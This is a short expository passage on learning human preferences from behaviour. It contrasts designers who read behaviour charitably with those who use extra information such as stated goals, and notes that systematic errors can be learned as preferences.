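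The successful experiments all used information besides people's behaviour. Hong and colleagues chose the landing pad's location, and Shah and colleagues either told their system what people wanted or started it from a rational planner. Outside the laboratory, a system could use a patient's stated goals, a smoker's regrets, or facts that show an evaluator chose a false answer. Any of these sources can be wrong, and a system has to interpret what people say about their goals before using it.

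A designer who interprets people charitably can do without these sources, because she treats what people do as good evidence of what they want. This works well enough when their errors are small or random. When the errors are systematic, the system learns them as preferences and may then help people make the same mistakes more efficiently. A designer who gives up charity can avoid this, but only if she has another way to decide that Alice's doughnut was a lapse rather than the lunch she preferred.
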